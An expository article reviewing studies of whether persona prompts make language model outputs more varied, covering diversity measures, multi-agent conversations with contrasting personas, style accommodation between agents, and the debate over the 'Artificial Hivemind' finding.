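# Persona prompts and the homogenisation of language model output: does an assigned persona override the habits of training?

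## Persona prompts, default habits and how sameness is measured

A persona prompt is an instruction that tells a language model which character, author or kind of person to write or answer as. It can be a single line ("you are a retired nurse") or a profile with dozens of entries. Without an assigned persona, a chat model writes in a default voice, which is the style and content it produces when given only a task. Outputs in that voice often resemble one another. Researchers call this homogenisation when the outputs are more alike than some stated comparison, such as human texts on the same task. Many experiments have tested whether a persona prompt overrides these habits or whether the outputs stay alike whatever the persona, and the results are mixed.

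The answer matters most to people who use personas to get variety. Some companies now put survey questions to a model that plays a cross-section of the public, which pollsters call silicon sampling. According to Pew Research Center's May 2026 *Q&A* on the future of polling, these estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate how much people disagree. Developers also use personas to produce synthetic training data, expecting thousands of imagined authors to write more varied text than one default author. Others build teams of agents, each a running instance of a model with its own prompt, and give each a different persona in the hope of getting different ideas.

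### How a persona prompt acts on a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the output is complete.

Models acquire these probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of books, articles, code and forum posts. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting such material well requires some model of the people in it. Continuing a forum argument well, for example, requires a sense of who is arguing. A model that has had only this stage is a base model. Post-training then adjusts it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, using example answers and rewards to make helpful and accurate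 replies more probable. The result is a chat model. According to Marks and colleagues, its default voice is that of one learned character.

A prompt changes none of what training has stored. It changes the text on which the model conditions its predictions, in the sense that probability theory gives to the word. Marks and colleagues describe an early demonstration with a base model: developers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant in front of a user's request, and the most probable continuation became a helpful reply. A persona prompt works by the same route. The model samples from

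p(text | task, persona)

which is the product of the next-token probabilities, each computed with the task, the persona and the text so far in view. So a persona matters only as far as it changes this distribution. If p(text | task, persona) is nearly the same as p(text | task), the persona has done nothing, however vivid its description.

A persona can also change some features of a text and not others. A model given a pirate persona and asked for the capital of France will change the words around "Paris", but it should still answer "Paris". A detailed task may leave the persona little influence over any feature of the text. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) gave the model DeepSeek-V3 creative-writing tasks under detailed personas ("a PR manager with insights into…") and under cut-down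 versions of them ("a PR manager"). The two responses tended to be more alike in content when the task prompt was longer, and they conclude that detailed instructions override the persona. But "override" is a strong word for this result, because the correlation was only 0.36 and the comparison was between two versions of a persona.

### Change, match and variety

Studies of personas often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the persona changes the output at all, whether the output matches the persona, and whether a set of personas is as varied as a set of people.

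Assigned personas usually change a model's output, but the answer depends on what one measures. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models filled in questionnaires about themselves in character. The assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the scores, and the choice of model accounted for 0.3%. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), the creativity score alone did not show the effect of personas. Teams of GPT-4.1 agents with different personas scored about the same for creativity as teams with none (0.267 against 0.269), but their ideas were less novel (0.480 against 0.541) and more useful (0.585 against 0.534).

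One survey experiment shows that a model can do well on measures of change and match but still fail on variety. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) used 14,000 synthetic respondents, each built from the recorded attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey. Each profile had 31 entries, including country, age, feelings about household income and 21 personal values. The model answered 15 attitude questions as each persona, and the real participant's answers served as the benchmark.

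The persona changed the output. When Suchecki and Florès put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 personas, about 82% of the variation lay between personas and the rest between repeated runs. The answers also matched the personas, in one sense rather too well. The researchers estimated from the human data what a typical person with each profile would say. GPT-5-mini's answers correlated 0.55 with that typical answer, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers. The model's answers correlated 0.26 with those of the particular individual behind each profile. The model did well at matching the typical answer, which seems the fairer target because a persona prompt describes a kind of person rather than an individual.

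As a population, the same respondents fell well short. The table takes the variance of human answers as 1.

| | Real respondents | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance of answers | 1 | 0.615 |
| Part that the profile predicts | 0.192 | 0.468 |
| Part that the profile does not predict | 0.808 | 0.147 |
| Effective dimensions across 15 questions | 9.67 | 5.31 |

The last row shows the number of independent patterns in the answers. It would be 15 if the answers to all the questions varied separately, and 1 if they all rose and fell together.

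The failure follows almost directly from how little a profile predicts, which is about a fifth of the variance in human answers. A model that gave the typical human answer for every profile would match each persona as well as possible, but its answers would have only that fifth of the variance. The rest comes from differences between people with the same profile. GPT-5-mini has a higher total mainly because it exaggerates the differences between profiles by a factor of 2.4. This partly offsets the missing variation within profiles, so the total variance of 0.615 makes the synthetic population look more like a human one than it is.

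Repeating the same prompt recovers little of the variation among people who share a profile, since variation between runs amounted to 12% of the human variance that the profile leaves unexplained. Noise from misread questions and carelessly ticked boxes is unlikely to explain the difference. Suchecki and Florès found that for humans to be as predictable from their profiles as the model is, more than three quarters of the variation in their answers to a typical question would have to be noise. The prompt is a better reason for caution. It always listed the personal values last, directly before the question, which may have led the model to rely on them more than it otherwise would.

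Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, use the term "persona collapse" for when many different personas produce a population less varied than the people it represents. Persona fidelity, which is how closely an output matches the assigned traits, cannot detect this collapse because it compares each output with its own persona, not with the other outputs.

### Counting words and comparing meanings

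Lexical diversity is the variety of words and word sequences in a set of texts. A common measure, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-word sequences by the total number of sequences. "The cat sat on the mat" has six words, five of them different, so its distinct-1 is 5/6. *PersonaHate* (2026), a persona-based dataset for research on hate speech, has a distinct-1 of 0.085 across 5,000 texts, compared with 0.074 for HateBenchSet, an earlier synthetic dataset. PersonaHate's vocabulary is also nearly twice as large, with 25,129 different words compared with 13,593.

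Text length distorts all such figures. Longer texts repeat common words more, which lowers the ratio, and have more room for rare words, which raises the vocabulary. Dividing each vocabulary by its ratio suggests that the *PersonaHate* texts average about 59 words and the HateBenchSet texts about 37. Part of the doubled vocabulary therefore comes from longer texts, and the lead in distinct-1 is, if anything, understated.

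Kambhatla and colleagues found the same problem with another measure, the compression ratio, which measures how far a standard file-compression program can shrink the texts (repetitive text shrinks more). With no persona, the model Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.77 and human writers scored 2.51. When told to keep to about the length of the human answer, the model scored 2.57, so most of the apparent gap in diversity was due to length.

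Word counts miss paraphrase. Two texts can share hardly a word and make the same point. For semantic diversity, the variety of meanings in a set of texts, researchers therefore turn to embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes for a text, placed so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The cosine similarity of embeddings a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

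Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, and the usual score for a set of texts is the average distance over all pairs.

The score is convenient, but it reflects more than ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors, with and without the persona of a poet known for startling imagery. The persona raised the number of directions in which each model's embeddings spread from 17.4 to 28.9. When another model sorted the metaphors by their core idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. Startling vocabulary may account for much of the spread. Four rewordings that assigned no persona, such as a plain request for a "creative" metaphor, also widened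 the spread, though by less. Some of the gain may therefore come from asking for originality rather than from the persona.

### Intra-class correlation

Sampling is random, so a model produces different texts from the same prompt on different runs. If researchers collect only one text per persona, they cannot tell whether a difference comes from the persona or the run. The risk depends on which feature they measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), repeated sampling accounted for about 11% of the variance in originality but 34% of the variance in fluency, meaning the number of ideas.

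The intra-class correlation separates the two sources. In the plain form that Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, set out for medical measurements, it is the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For personas, that is the share of variation lying between personas and not between repeated samples of one persona. The usual estimate from data is

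ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

where k is the number of samples per persona, MSB is the mean square between personas and MSW the mean square within them.

Suppose three texts from persona A average 10, 12 and 14 words per sentence, and three from persona B average 18, 20 and 22. The persona means are 12 and 20, and the overall mean is 16. MSB is the sum of the squared distances between each persona mean and the overall mean, multiplied by the three texts per persona and divided by the number of personas minus one: 3 × (16 + 16) / 1 = 96. MSW is the sum of the squared distances between each text and its own persona's mean, divided by the four remaining degrees of freedom: (4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 4. The correlation is then (96 − 4) / (96 + 2 × 4) = 92/104, or about 0.88, so most of the variation in sentence length comes from the persona.

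If persona B instead gives 11, 13 and 15, MSW is still 4, but MSB drops to 1.5 and the estimate becomes −2.5/9.5, or about −0.26. A share of variance cannot be negative, so an estimate below zero means that the personas differ by no more than repeated runs of one persona do.

Xiao and colleagues applied this formula to free text. They had models write three self-introductions for each persona and measured seven features, such as word count and the rate of hedging words. The average correlation ranged from 0.17 for MiniMax-M2-Her, a model made for role-play, to 0.51 for Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model. These figures are low compared with the 92% for questionnaire scores in *Stable Personas*. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and personas, but it suggests that a persona affects what a model states about itself far more than how it writes.

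Personas can have a high correlation and still produce similar text. If persona A gave 11.9, 12.0 and 12.1 words per sentence and persona B gave 12.9, 13.0 and 13.1, the correlation would be 0.98, although the personas differ by only one word. Similarly, Qwen3-4B had the most consistent personas in the study, yet about one in seven of its self-introductions opened with the same sentence frame.

### Alike compared with what

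A score on any of these measures is high or low only relative to another score. As Schaeffer and colleagues write, "Homogeneity is a comparative property". They were responding to a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, which argued that language models have converged on an "Artificial Hivemind" and treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of it. Responses to unrelated prompts scored about 0.11, but that baseline is too low, because answers to the same prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary whether or not models have converged. When Schaeffer and colleagues took pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas (time as a river, time as a thief), the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-prompt pairs in the original paper. This stricter comparison still suggests some convergence, though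 much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts implied.

Human texts are the most important comparison for claims about lost variety. People have described time as a river since Heraclitus, so a model that constantly does the same may be accurately reproducing a human habit. But human texts are getting harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to gather human metaphors from crowdworkers and stopped because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

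Measuring the effect of a persona requires comparing the same model on the same task with and without one. *PersonaHate* doesn't do this in its comparison with HateBenchSet, whose texts came from a mixture of GPT-3, GPT-4 and three other models, so its lead could be partly due to the choice of model as well as the personas. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) does include this control, comparing one Qwen model with and without personas. It then compares that model with a mixture of five models that all have personas, and expresses both differences as fractions of the diversity of human groups of the same size.

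## Agents given contrasting writing styles

Comparing a model with and without a persona shows whether the persona changes what the model writes at first, but not whether the change lasts once text by other writers enters the prompt. To test this, some researchers have given agents opposite personas and let them read one another's work. If the personas hold, the agents' writing should stay different. A 2024 experiment used a single exchange, and a much larger one from 2026 used conversations of 200 rounds.

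### Creative and analytical agents

*LLM Agents in Interaction* (Frisch and Giulianelli, 2024) describes an experiment with two personas, each written in one sentence. The creative agents were extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience. The analytical agents were introverted, antagonistic, unconscientious, emotionally stable and closed to experience. The labels are loose, since the analytical prompt doesn't mention analysis. The profiles are also more extreme than those of real people, who tend to mix high and low scores. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because it used GPT-3.5, the model behind the early versions of ChatGPT.

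Each agent first filled in the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire with 44 short statements ("is talkative", "tends to be lazy") rated from 1 to 5. It then wrote a personal story of about 800 words, with instructions not to mention its traits, and filled in the questionnaire again. In the other version of the experiment, the writing prompt ended with a story by an agent from the opposite group. The table gives the average scores. Each trait has eight to ten statements, so the maximum score is between 40 and 50.

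| Trait | Creative, before writing | Analytical, before writing | Analytical, after writing alone | Analytical, after reading a creative agent's story and writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 35 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| Agreeableness | 41 | 11 | 21 | 18 |
| Conscientiousness | 37 | 18 | 32 | 26 |
| Openness | 47 | 15 | 29 | 22 |
| Neuroticism | 16 | 13 | 15 | 17 |

Before the agents wrote anything, the groups' scores were far apart on all of the five traits except neuroticism. The creative agents scored 16 on neuroticism, an average of 2 per statement, which means "disagree a little". This is odd because the only description they were given includes the word "neurotic". GPT-3.5 may have had a habit of sounding calm that the persona did not override.

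After writing a story, the analytical agents scored much closer to the creative ones, although they had read nothing by a creative agent. Their conscientiousness rose from 18 to 32, close to the creative group's 37. The creative agents' averages didn't change. Analytical agents that had read a creative agent's story drifted too, but less far on agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. So imitation cannot be the main cause, and Frisch and Giulianelli describe the analytical agents as inconsistent. My best guess is that they slid back to the model's default voice, since a friendly, orderly assistant would score high on those three traits.

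 But Frisch and Giulianelli did not test agents without a persona, so nobody can check this against their data.

Frisch and Giulianelli counted the words in each story by category (pronouns, anger, positive emotion and so on) and trained a simple classifier to identify the writer's group from those counts. It was right 98.5% of the time when the agents had written alone. This may be partly because the stories sometimes included phrases such as "as an extrovert, I am" despite the instructions. When the agents had read a story from the other group, accuracy fell to 66%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

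The creative agents' language changed more than the analytical agents'. They took up words for sadness and negative emotion that had been typical of the analytical group, but their questionnaire answers stayed the same. An agent could therefore keep describing itself as warm and outgoing while writing a gloomy story. Frisch and Giulianelli suggest that the analytical agents adapted less because their prompt made them closed to experience.

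The correlations in the paper's appendix suggest that the two groups' styles partly reversed, rather than only blurring. Among agents that wrote alone, extraversion scores correlated 0.70 with words for positive emotion and −0.66 with angry words. Among agents that had read a story from the other group, the correlations were −0.23 and 0.27. The extraverted agents now wrote slightly angrier stories than the introverted ones, presumably because each had borrowed from the story in its prompt. If so, the classifier's remaining accuracy may come partly from the partner's style rather than from what was left of the agent's own.

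All this followed from one agent reading one story, with no reply. The prompt also presented that story as the last response to the same question, which may have encouraged the agent to imitate it.

### Three voices in a long conversation

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) used much newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and let three agents talk for 200 to 1,000 rounds. Their standard set-up has no persona, task or topic. The prompt gives each agent a name, places it in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules" and invites it to do whatever it wants. The agents speak in random order. Each sees the latest exchanges and older ones that a search program retrieves as relevant. A separate model routes the messages but adds nothing to them.

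In some of the 200-round runs, the agents had contrasting personas. One set of personas differed in voice:

- The sensory agent experiences everything through textures, colours and small concrete details.
- The structural agent looks for patterns and trade-offs, and likes to propose frameworks.
- The narrative agent treats the conversation as a story with characters, arcs and callbacks.

The sensory agent's prompt prohibits copying the other agents' style, and the structural agent's prompt prohibits merely mirroring them. The narrative agent's prompt has no such rule, but all three prompts describe the other agents as real beings, not copies.

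Another set of personas drew on the Wikipedia biographies of three scholars. Herbert Simon studied how people make decisions with limited time and knowledge. Judea Pearl developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science, asks whether a test could have exposed a claim's flaws. Each biography covers the scholar's work, style of reasoning and behaviour in a research group. Kong and colleagues tested the three voices on four models and the biographies on two of them.

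To measure range of meaning, they cut every run into blocks of ten rounds. They pooled everything the three agents wrote in a block and computed one embedding for it. If e₁ is the embedding of the first block and eₜ that of block t, then

within-run diversity = 1 − cos(eₜ, e₁)

This is the distance between the conversation at block t and its opening. Cross-run diversity is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of separate runs of the same set-up at the same block, taken over all pairs of runs.

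These distances track meaning reasonably well. Kong and colleagues had two other models rate 200 pairs of blocks for similarity of meaning, without access to the distances. The two models' ratings correlated with distance at −0.86 and −0.72.

### How far the conversations moved

In 15 standard runs of 1,000 rounds, the average distance between the second half of the conversation and its opening ten rounds was only 0.192. The agents kept using new words throughout. In the last 200 rounds, new words appeared at about twice the rate that random draws from the run's own vocabulary would produce.

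The distance from the opening cannot by itself show a collapse. It starts at zero by definition, rises and then levels off, which shows only that a conversation has stopped moving away from its opening. Other measures do show some narrowing. The Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different items a sample contains, fell slightly as a share of sample size, from 0.716 in the first third of the runs to 0.696 in the last third. The drop was clearer in a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together and doesn't use embeddings. The effective number of topics in a block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

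Kong and colleagues also compared models with people by having agents discuss six questions that people had discussed on the Reddit forum AskReddit. They compared 20,000 tokens of each discussion in windows of 200 tokens. The average distance from the opening window was 0.507 for the human threads and 0.367 for the models' conversations. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the human figure, at 0.434, and GPT-5.6 Luna was furthest from it, at 0.282. The Vendi score, which here measured variety within each stretch of text, differed even more, at 0.562 for people and 0.249 for models.

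A larger comparison used 2,000 Reddit threads and measured each message against the first. Adjusting for message length reduced the gap between people and models from 0.33 to between 0.21 and 0.25.

Answers in a Reddit thread are probably more varied than a conversation among three people, though, because many strangers answer the same question, often without reading one another. Adjusting for the number of contributors reduced the gap on the six questions only from 0.140 to 0.126, but six threads are a small sample for such a correction. A long conversation among three people would be a better comparison. The agents in these comparisons also had no contrasting personas, so the results concern the models' default behaviour.

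### What the personas changed

The effects of the personas appear in regression tables near the end of the paper's supplement. Each figure below is the average difference from the standard prompt over the 200 rounds. A positive number would mean that personas widened the range of meaning. An asterisk marks a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Model | Three voices, within run | Biographies, within run | Three voices, across runs | Biographies, across runs |
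|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.019 | not tested | −0.077* | not tested |
| GPT-4-mini | −0.018 | −0.034 | −0.110 | −0.117 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.014 | −0.069* | −0.094* | −0.090* |
| Phi-4 | −0.086 | not tested | −0.199* | not tested |

All twelve differences are negative. Contrasting personas did not widen any model's range of meaning on either measure, and in several cases narrowed it.

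Two other prompts help to interpret this result. One made the agents an explorer, a critic and a keeper of open ideas, and explicitly asked them not to converge, but it lowered within-run diversity in all four models. The other added a strict rule against repeating earlier topics to the standard prompt. It raised within-run diversity in all four models, by 0.019 to 0.089, though none of the increases was significant. Perhaps agents keep returning to a detailed role because it stays in the prompt for the whole conversation. That would fit with Kambhatla and colleagues' finding that long task prompts tended to go with more similar responses.

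### Distinct voices can score low

Kong and colleagues pooled the agents' text before computing the embedding, so these scores cannot show that the three voices merged.

Suppose that the sensory, structural and narrative agents write texts with embeddings a, b and c, all at right angles to one another, and that each agent keeps its voice for the whole run. The pooled text of every block then has an embedding that points roughly in the direction a + b + c. By this measure the last block is identical to the first, and so is any block from another run with the same three personas, so within-run and cross-run diversity are both 0. Agents that followed their personas perfectly would therefore get the lowest possible score on both measures, while agents that dropped their personas and changed topics in a single voice would score well.

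The example is simpler than real text, but it shows why lower diversity across runs doesn't clearly show that personas failed. If personas work, runs that share the same three long descriptions should be more alike than standard runs, which share only a short prompt that leaves the subject open.

Another problem is that the biographies steer all three agents to the same subject. Simon's persona is about whether a system has stabilised around "a small set of attractor-like solutions", Pearl's is about "what is driving convergence", and Mayo's is about separating "lexical novelty from conceptual novelty". These are also the experiment's own questions, so three agents with such prompts could easily spend 200 rounds discussing research methods in three quite different manners.

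A fairer test of style would check whether a classifier can still tell the sensory agent from the structural one at round 200, much as Frisch and Giulianelli did with their two groups. Kong and colleagues report no such test for the three voices, but they ran a similar one on models. They trained a classifier on short runs to recognise which of five models had written a round of conversation, then applied it to the 1,000-round runs. It was right 93% of the time in the first 200 rounds and 99% in the last 200, so each model remained recognisable while its range of meaning levelled off. The classifier may have relied on recurring topics as well as style, but the result shows that lasting differences between writers can coexist with a low diversity score.

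The samples are also small. With three runs per condition, cross-run diversity is calculated from three pairs, and each run appears in two of them. When Kong and colleagues ran six standard conversations per model, the average standard error of cross-run diversity fell from 0.066 with three runs to 0.033 with six. Some of the persona effects in the table are not much larger than the error for three runs.

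Small samples can also hide gains. Running the agents in AutoGen, a different program for managing conversations between agents, raised Phi-4's within-run diversity by 0.200. This increase exceeded the average distance of 0.192 in the long standard runs, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

The experiment gives good reason to doubt that contrasting personas make agents explore more ideas, but it does not show whether the agents kept their assigned styles.

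### Other attempts to widen the range

Kong and colleagues tried many changes besides personas. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens, from 0 to 2 multiplied Phi-4's vocabulary by about 36. But its within-run diversity fell from 0.15 to 0.02, because the text had become fragments of several languages and computer code. Even putting three different models in one conversation barely changed within-run diversity (−0.011).

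Agents might converge because chat models agree too readily. To test this, the researchers used activation steering, which shifts a model's internal numerical values in a chosen direction while it runs. Llama-3-8B's tendency to match a user's stated view fell by 58%. The steered model had trouble agreeing even that 2 + 2 = 4, but its conversations were no more varied than before.

Kong and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen-7B, with rewards for writing differently from what it and the other agents had already written. It quickly did so, but then produced nonsense. One run settled into repeating "next step" in English and Chinese. Because each run produced different nonsense, cross-run diversity rose by 0.259, the only significant increase on that measure. The researchers rightly don't count this as a success.

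### Copying earlier patterns forward

Kong and colleagues propose that a conversation's history keeps it on the same phrases and themes. Each message becomes part of the context for the next ones, so a phrase or theme that is common early on becomes more probable. The agents then use it again, and it fills still more of the context. A single agent responding to its own earlier messages levelled off in much the same way, so the process doesn't require a second agent.

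Their most detailed evidence comes from attention heads, the components of a model that set how much weight each earlier token gets in the next prediction. Some, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns. If "Judea Pearl" appeared earlier in a text, these heads make "Pearl" more probable when "Judea" appears again.

The researchers located the induction heads in Llama-3-8B by feeding it random token sequences, each repeated once, so that it could predict the repeat only by copying. They then ran conversation transcripts through the model. In 759 places, a token recurred that had usually been followed by one particular token but sometimes by others. The usual successor's raw score was on average 3.92 higher than the alternatives', equivalent to being about 50 times as probable, and it was the model's top prediction in 61% of cases. The margin was larger in rounds where the heads gave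 more weight to the earlier occurrence (r = 0.62), and that weight grew slightly over the conversation.

This is decent evidence that copying happens, but weaker evidence that it limits the range of meaning. The word that usually follows another in a conversation is often the one that usually follows it in English generally, so a model would favour it anyway. A direct test would be to switch the heads off and check whether the conversation covers a wider range of meaning. Kong and colleagues report no such test and call the mechanism a candidate.

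The researchers also tracked common and rare words from the start of each run. After 200 rounds, 92% of the common words were still in use, compared with 17% of the rare ones. But rare words are likely to drop out of any text, and the researchers give no human figure for comparison. A file compression test shows more convincingly that later text depended increasingly on what that particular conversation had already covered. Late blocks of text compressed better alongside their own run's history than alongside the history of another run by the same model, and this advantage grew over time.

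The results of two interventions fit this explanation less well. If copying from the context keeps diversity low, removing the agents' long-term memory should raise it, but in GPT-4-mini removal lowered cross-run diversity by 0.178. Another method penalised candidate words that would make a message resemble recent ones, and within-run diversity was 0.110, compared with 0.144 under ordinary sampling. Neither result is decisive, because the latest exchanges stayed in the prompt in both cases, but copying is probably only part of the explanation.

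### Adapting to a partner's style

If models repeat patterns from their context, they should pick up a partner's style as well as their own earlier themes. Several studies have measured this directly, and they provide some of the information that pooled embeddings miss.

Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) wrote 17 "language personas" for *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*. One persona was poetic and fond of metaphor, another was hesitant and often trailed off, and another was blunt. Pairs of agents with these personas then discussed what makes a good day. For each grammatical construction in the second half of a conversation, the researchers checked whether the partner had used it in the first half, and whether a random speaker from another conversation had used it.

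Agents were more likely to share constructions with their own partner than with agents in other conversations. The effect for GPT-4o was 0.198 on the scale of the statistical model, close to the 0.228 that the researchers measured in human telephone calls. It was larger for Llama-3-8B. A return to the model's default style would not by itself explain this difference, because it would make agents resemble those in other conversations as much as their own partners.

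Kandra and colleagues then ran about 500 conversations per model between a "smooth and reassuring" agent and an "analytical and precise" one. The two agents' sentence structures grew steadily more alike, with the largest change in the first 200 words. The researchers did not compare this result with agents that had never talked to each other, so a shared drift toward the model's default voice could explain some of it. In the main experiment, they excluded twelve of the 136 GPT-4o conversations, arguably those where the personas had disappeared most completely, because the agents had got stuck in loops of farewells or affirmations.

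Newer models may adapt less. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, paired personas of unequal status, such as a principal and a teacher or a bishop and a priest, for conversations of up to 15 turns. They measured how often each persona used eight kinds of small words, including articles, pronouns and conjunctions. They also paired each role with itself to establish its norm. A principal talking to a teacher counts as adapting on articles if its rate of using them is closer to the teachers' norm than to the principals' norm.

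Llama, Qwen and Phi agents adapted their use of about six to seven of the eight kinds of words. For Llama 3.1 8B, most of this adaptation had happened by turn five. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 adapted on about four. Vijjini and colleagues suggest that heavier training has made the GPT models more neutral, but chance would also produce about four out of eight. If GPT-5's principals and teachers used these words at nearly the same rates to begin with, chance would determine which norm they ended up closer to. The measure counts the direction of a change but not its size, so it cannot distinguish a persona that keeps its own style despite its partner's from one that never had a distinct style.

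Models also adapt to human users when no persona is assigned. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Her measure is the probability that a reply contains a given kind of word when the previous message did, minus the overall probability that a reply contains it. In English, ChatGPT scored 0.068 for function words such as articles and pronouns, about twice the users' 0.035. For common nouns, ChatGPT scored 0.442 and users 0.141, though an answer often has to name what the question was about. The scores did not consistently increase during a conversation, so ChatGPT seems to adapt mostly to the latest message.

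Training affects how closely a model matches the style of the speaker it is replying to. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 Gemma and Llama models take over one speaker's part in existing dialogues, including radio interviews and film scripts. The models often matched the other speaker's style more closely than the original human reply had. Chat models generally matched it less closely than base models, though they repeated more of the other speaker's proper nouns. Larger models adapted slightly less than smaller ones, but the difference was not significant.

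Blevins and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from pretraining, where many documents have a single author and a model learns to continue a text in the style it already has. Chat models seem to adapt less partly because they have verbal habits of their own. The largest Gemma chat model, for example, used conjunctions more often than either the human speakers or its base counterpart, whatever the other speaker did. An agent that resists its partner's style may therefore be keeping to the model's default voice rather than to its assigned persona.

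The same study's one finding in favour of distinct voices was that, on most measures, a model's first reply resembled the earlier turns of the speaker it had replaced more than those of the other speaker. The models followed both styles in the conversation and continued the right one. But they had several turns by a real person to continue, whereas an agent with a newly assigned persona has only a description.

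## Text written with and without a persona

In a conversation, the effect of a persona is hard to separate from the effect of the partner's text. Experiments on single responses avoid this problem by giving one model the same task with and without a persona. Interpreting the results requires knowing how similar a model's responses are without a persona. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this on a large scale in *Artificial Hivemind*.

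### Responses in the default voice

Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4 and chose 100 for the experiment. They tested more than 70 models and discussed 25 in detail. Each model responded to each request 50 times at a temperature of 1. For each model and request, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of responses.

The average was above 0.8 for 79% of these combinations. Responses by different models were nearly as close, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Models from one developer may share training data, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by different companies, also used some of the same phrases to describe a range of iPhone cases.

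The models did keep some habits of their own. Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 responses to each request and picked out the 50 most alike, which came from about eight models on average. They read this as convergence, because all 50 would come from one model if every model wrote in a completely distinct way. But Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 responses drawn at random would come from about 22 models, so the most similar responses still tended to come from the same few models.

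### Metaphors for time

The study's best-known example is the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time". Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of the responses in two dimensions and at first reported that the responses "form just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. The current version of the paper more cautiously describes two prominent regions in the plot.

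A two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the information in an embedding. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained 2,150 responses from 43 of the original study's models, and such a plot preserved less than a fifth of the variance in the responses' embeddings. So they used another model, Claude Fable 5, to record what each response compared time to. They did the same for 750 responses from 15 mostly newer models.

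| Time compared to | 43 models from the original study | 15 mostly newer models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 3.3% | 13.6% |
| A sculptor | 1.3% | 18.4% |

The second column adds up to more than 100% because 132 of the 750 responses gave a list of metaphors to choose from. Of the 617 that gave only one metaphor, 85% used the river.

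The two-cluster description is therefore wrong, but the correct one makes the models look more uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that one metaphor dominates, but they argue that the others already appear occasionally without any special prompt, so a different prompt might make them more common.

Responses about time are also unusually uniform. When Schaeffer and colleagues had the same model sort metaphors on 12 topics by their core idea, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the responses about time but only 23% of those about nature. Across all 12 topics, the average similarity between responses by the same model was 0.805. This is consistent with the original study, so the newer models don't seem to have become more varied.

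### A stricter comparison

Schaeffer and colleagues' stricter comparison, between responses that share a prompt but not an idea, worked as follows:

1. They took the responses that the 43 models had given to one prompt.
2. They sorted these responses by idea in two ways. One was a clustering program that grouped the embeddings, which they used for 50 prompts. The other was Claude Fable 5, which read 100 responses to each of 15 prompts and assigned every response to one core idea.
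3. They paired responses from different groups, such as a river metaphor with a thief metaphor.
4. They counted how many of these pairs passed the threshold of 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues had used.
5. They compared this share with the 61% that the original study reported for responses to the same prompt, whatever their ideas.

Responses in the original study passed the threshold 1.9 times as often as responses with different ideas when grouped by the clustering program, and 3.1 times as often when grouped by the model's labels.

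This remaining effect shows that models repeat ideas, but not that they do so more than people. Human answers would also score higher than pairs chosen to have different ideas if some people had the same idea. The two sets of responses are also not quite equivalent, because the 61% refers to responses by one model at a time, using min-p sampling at a temperature of 2, whereas the pairs with different ideas came from a pool of 43 models.

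Cosine similarity is also only a rough guide to whether two texts share an idea. Given one pair that does and one that doesn't, the first pair scores higher only about 73% of the time.

### The poet and other rewordings

Min-p sampling is meant to make responses more varied, but it left so many alike that Jiang and colleagues originally concluded the solution had to come from training. In the current version of their paper, they treat training as one part of the solution, alongside sampling methods and other changes users can make themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is not evidence about prompts, and they tested five rewordings on the 12 topics.

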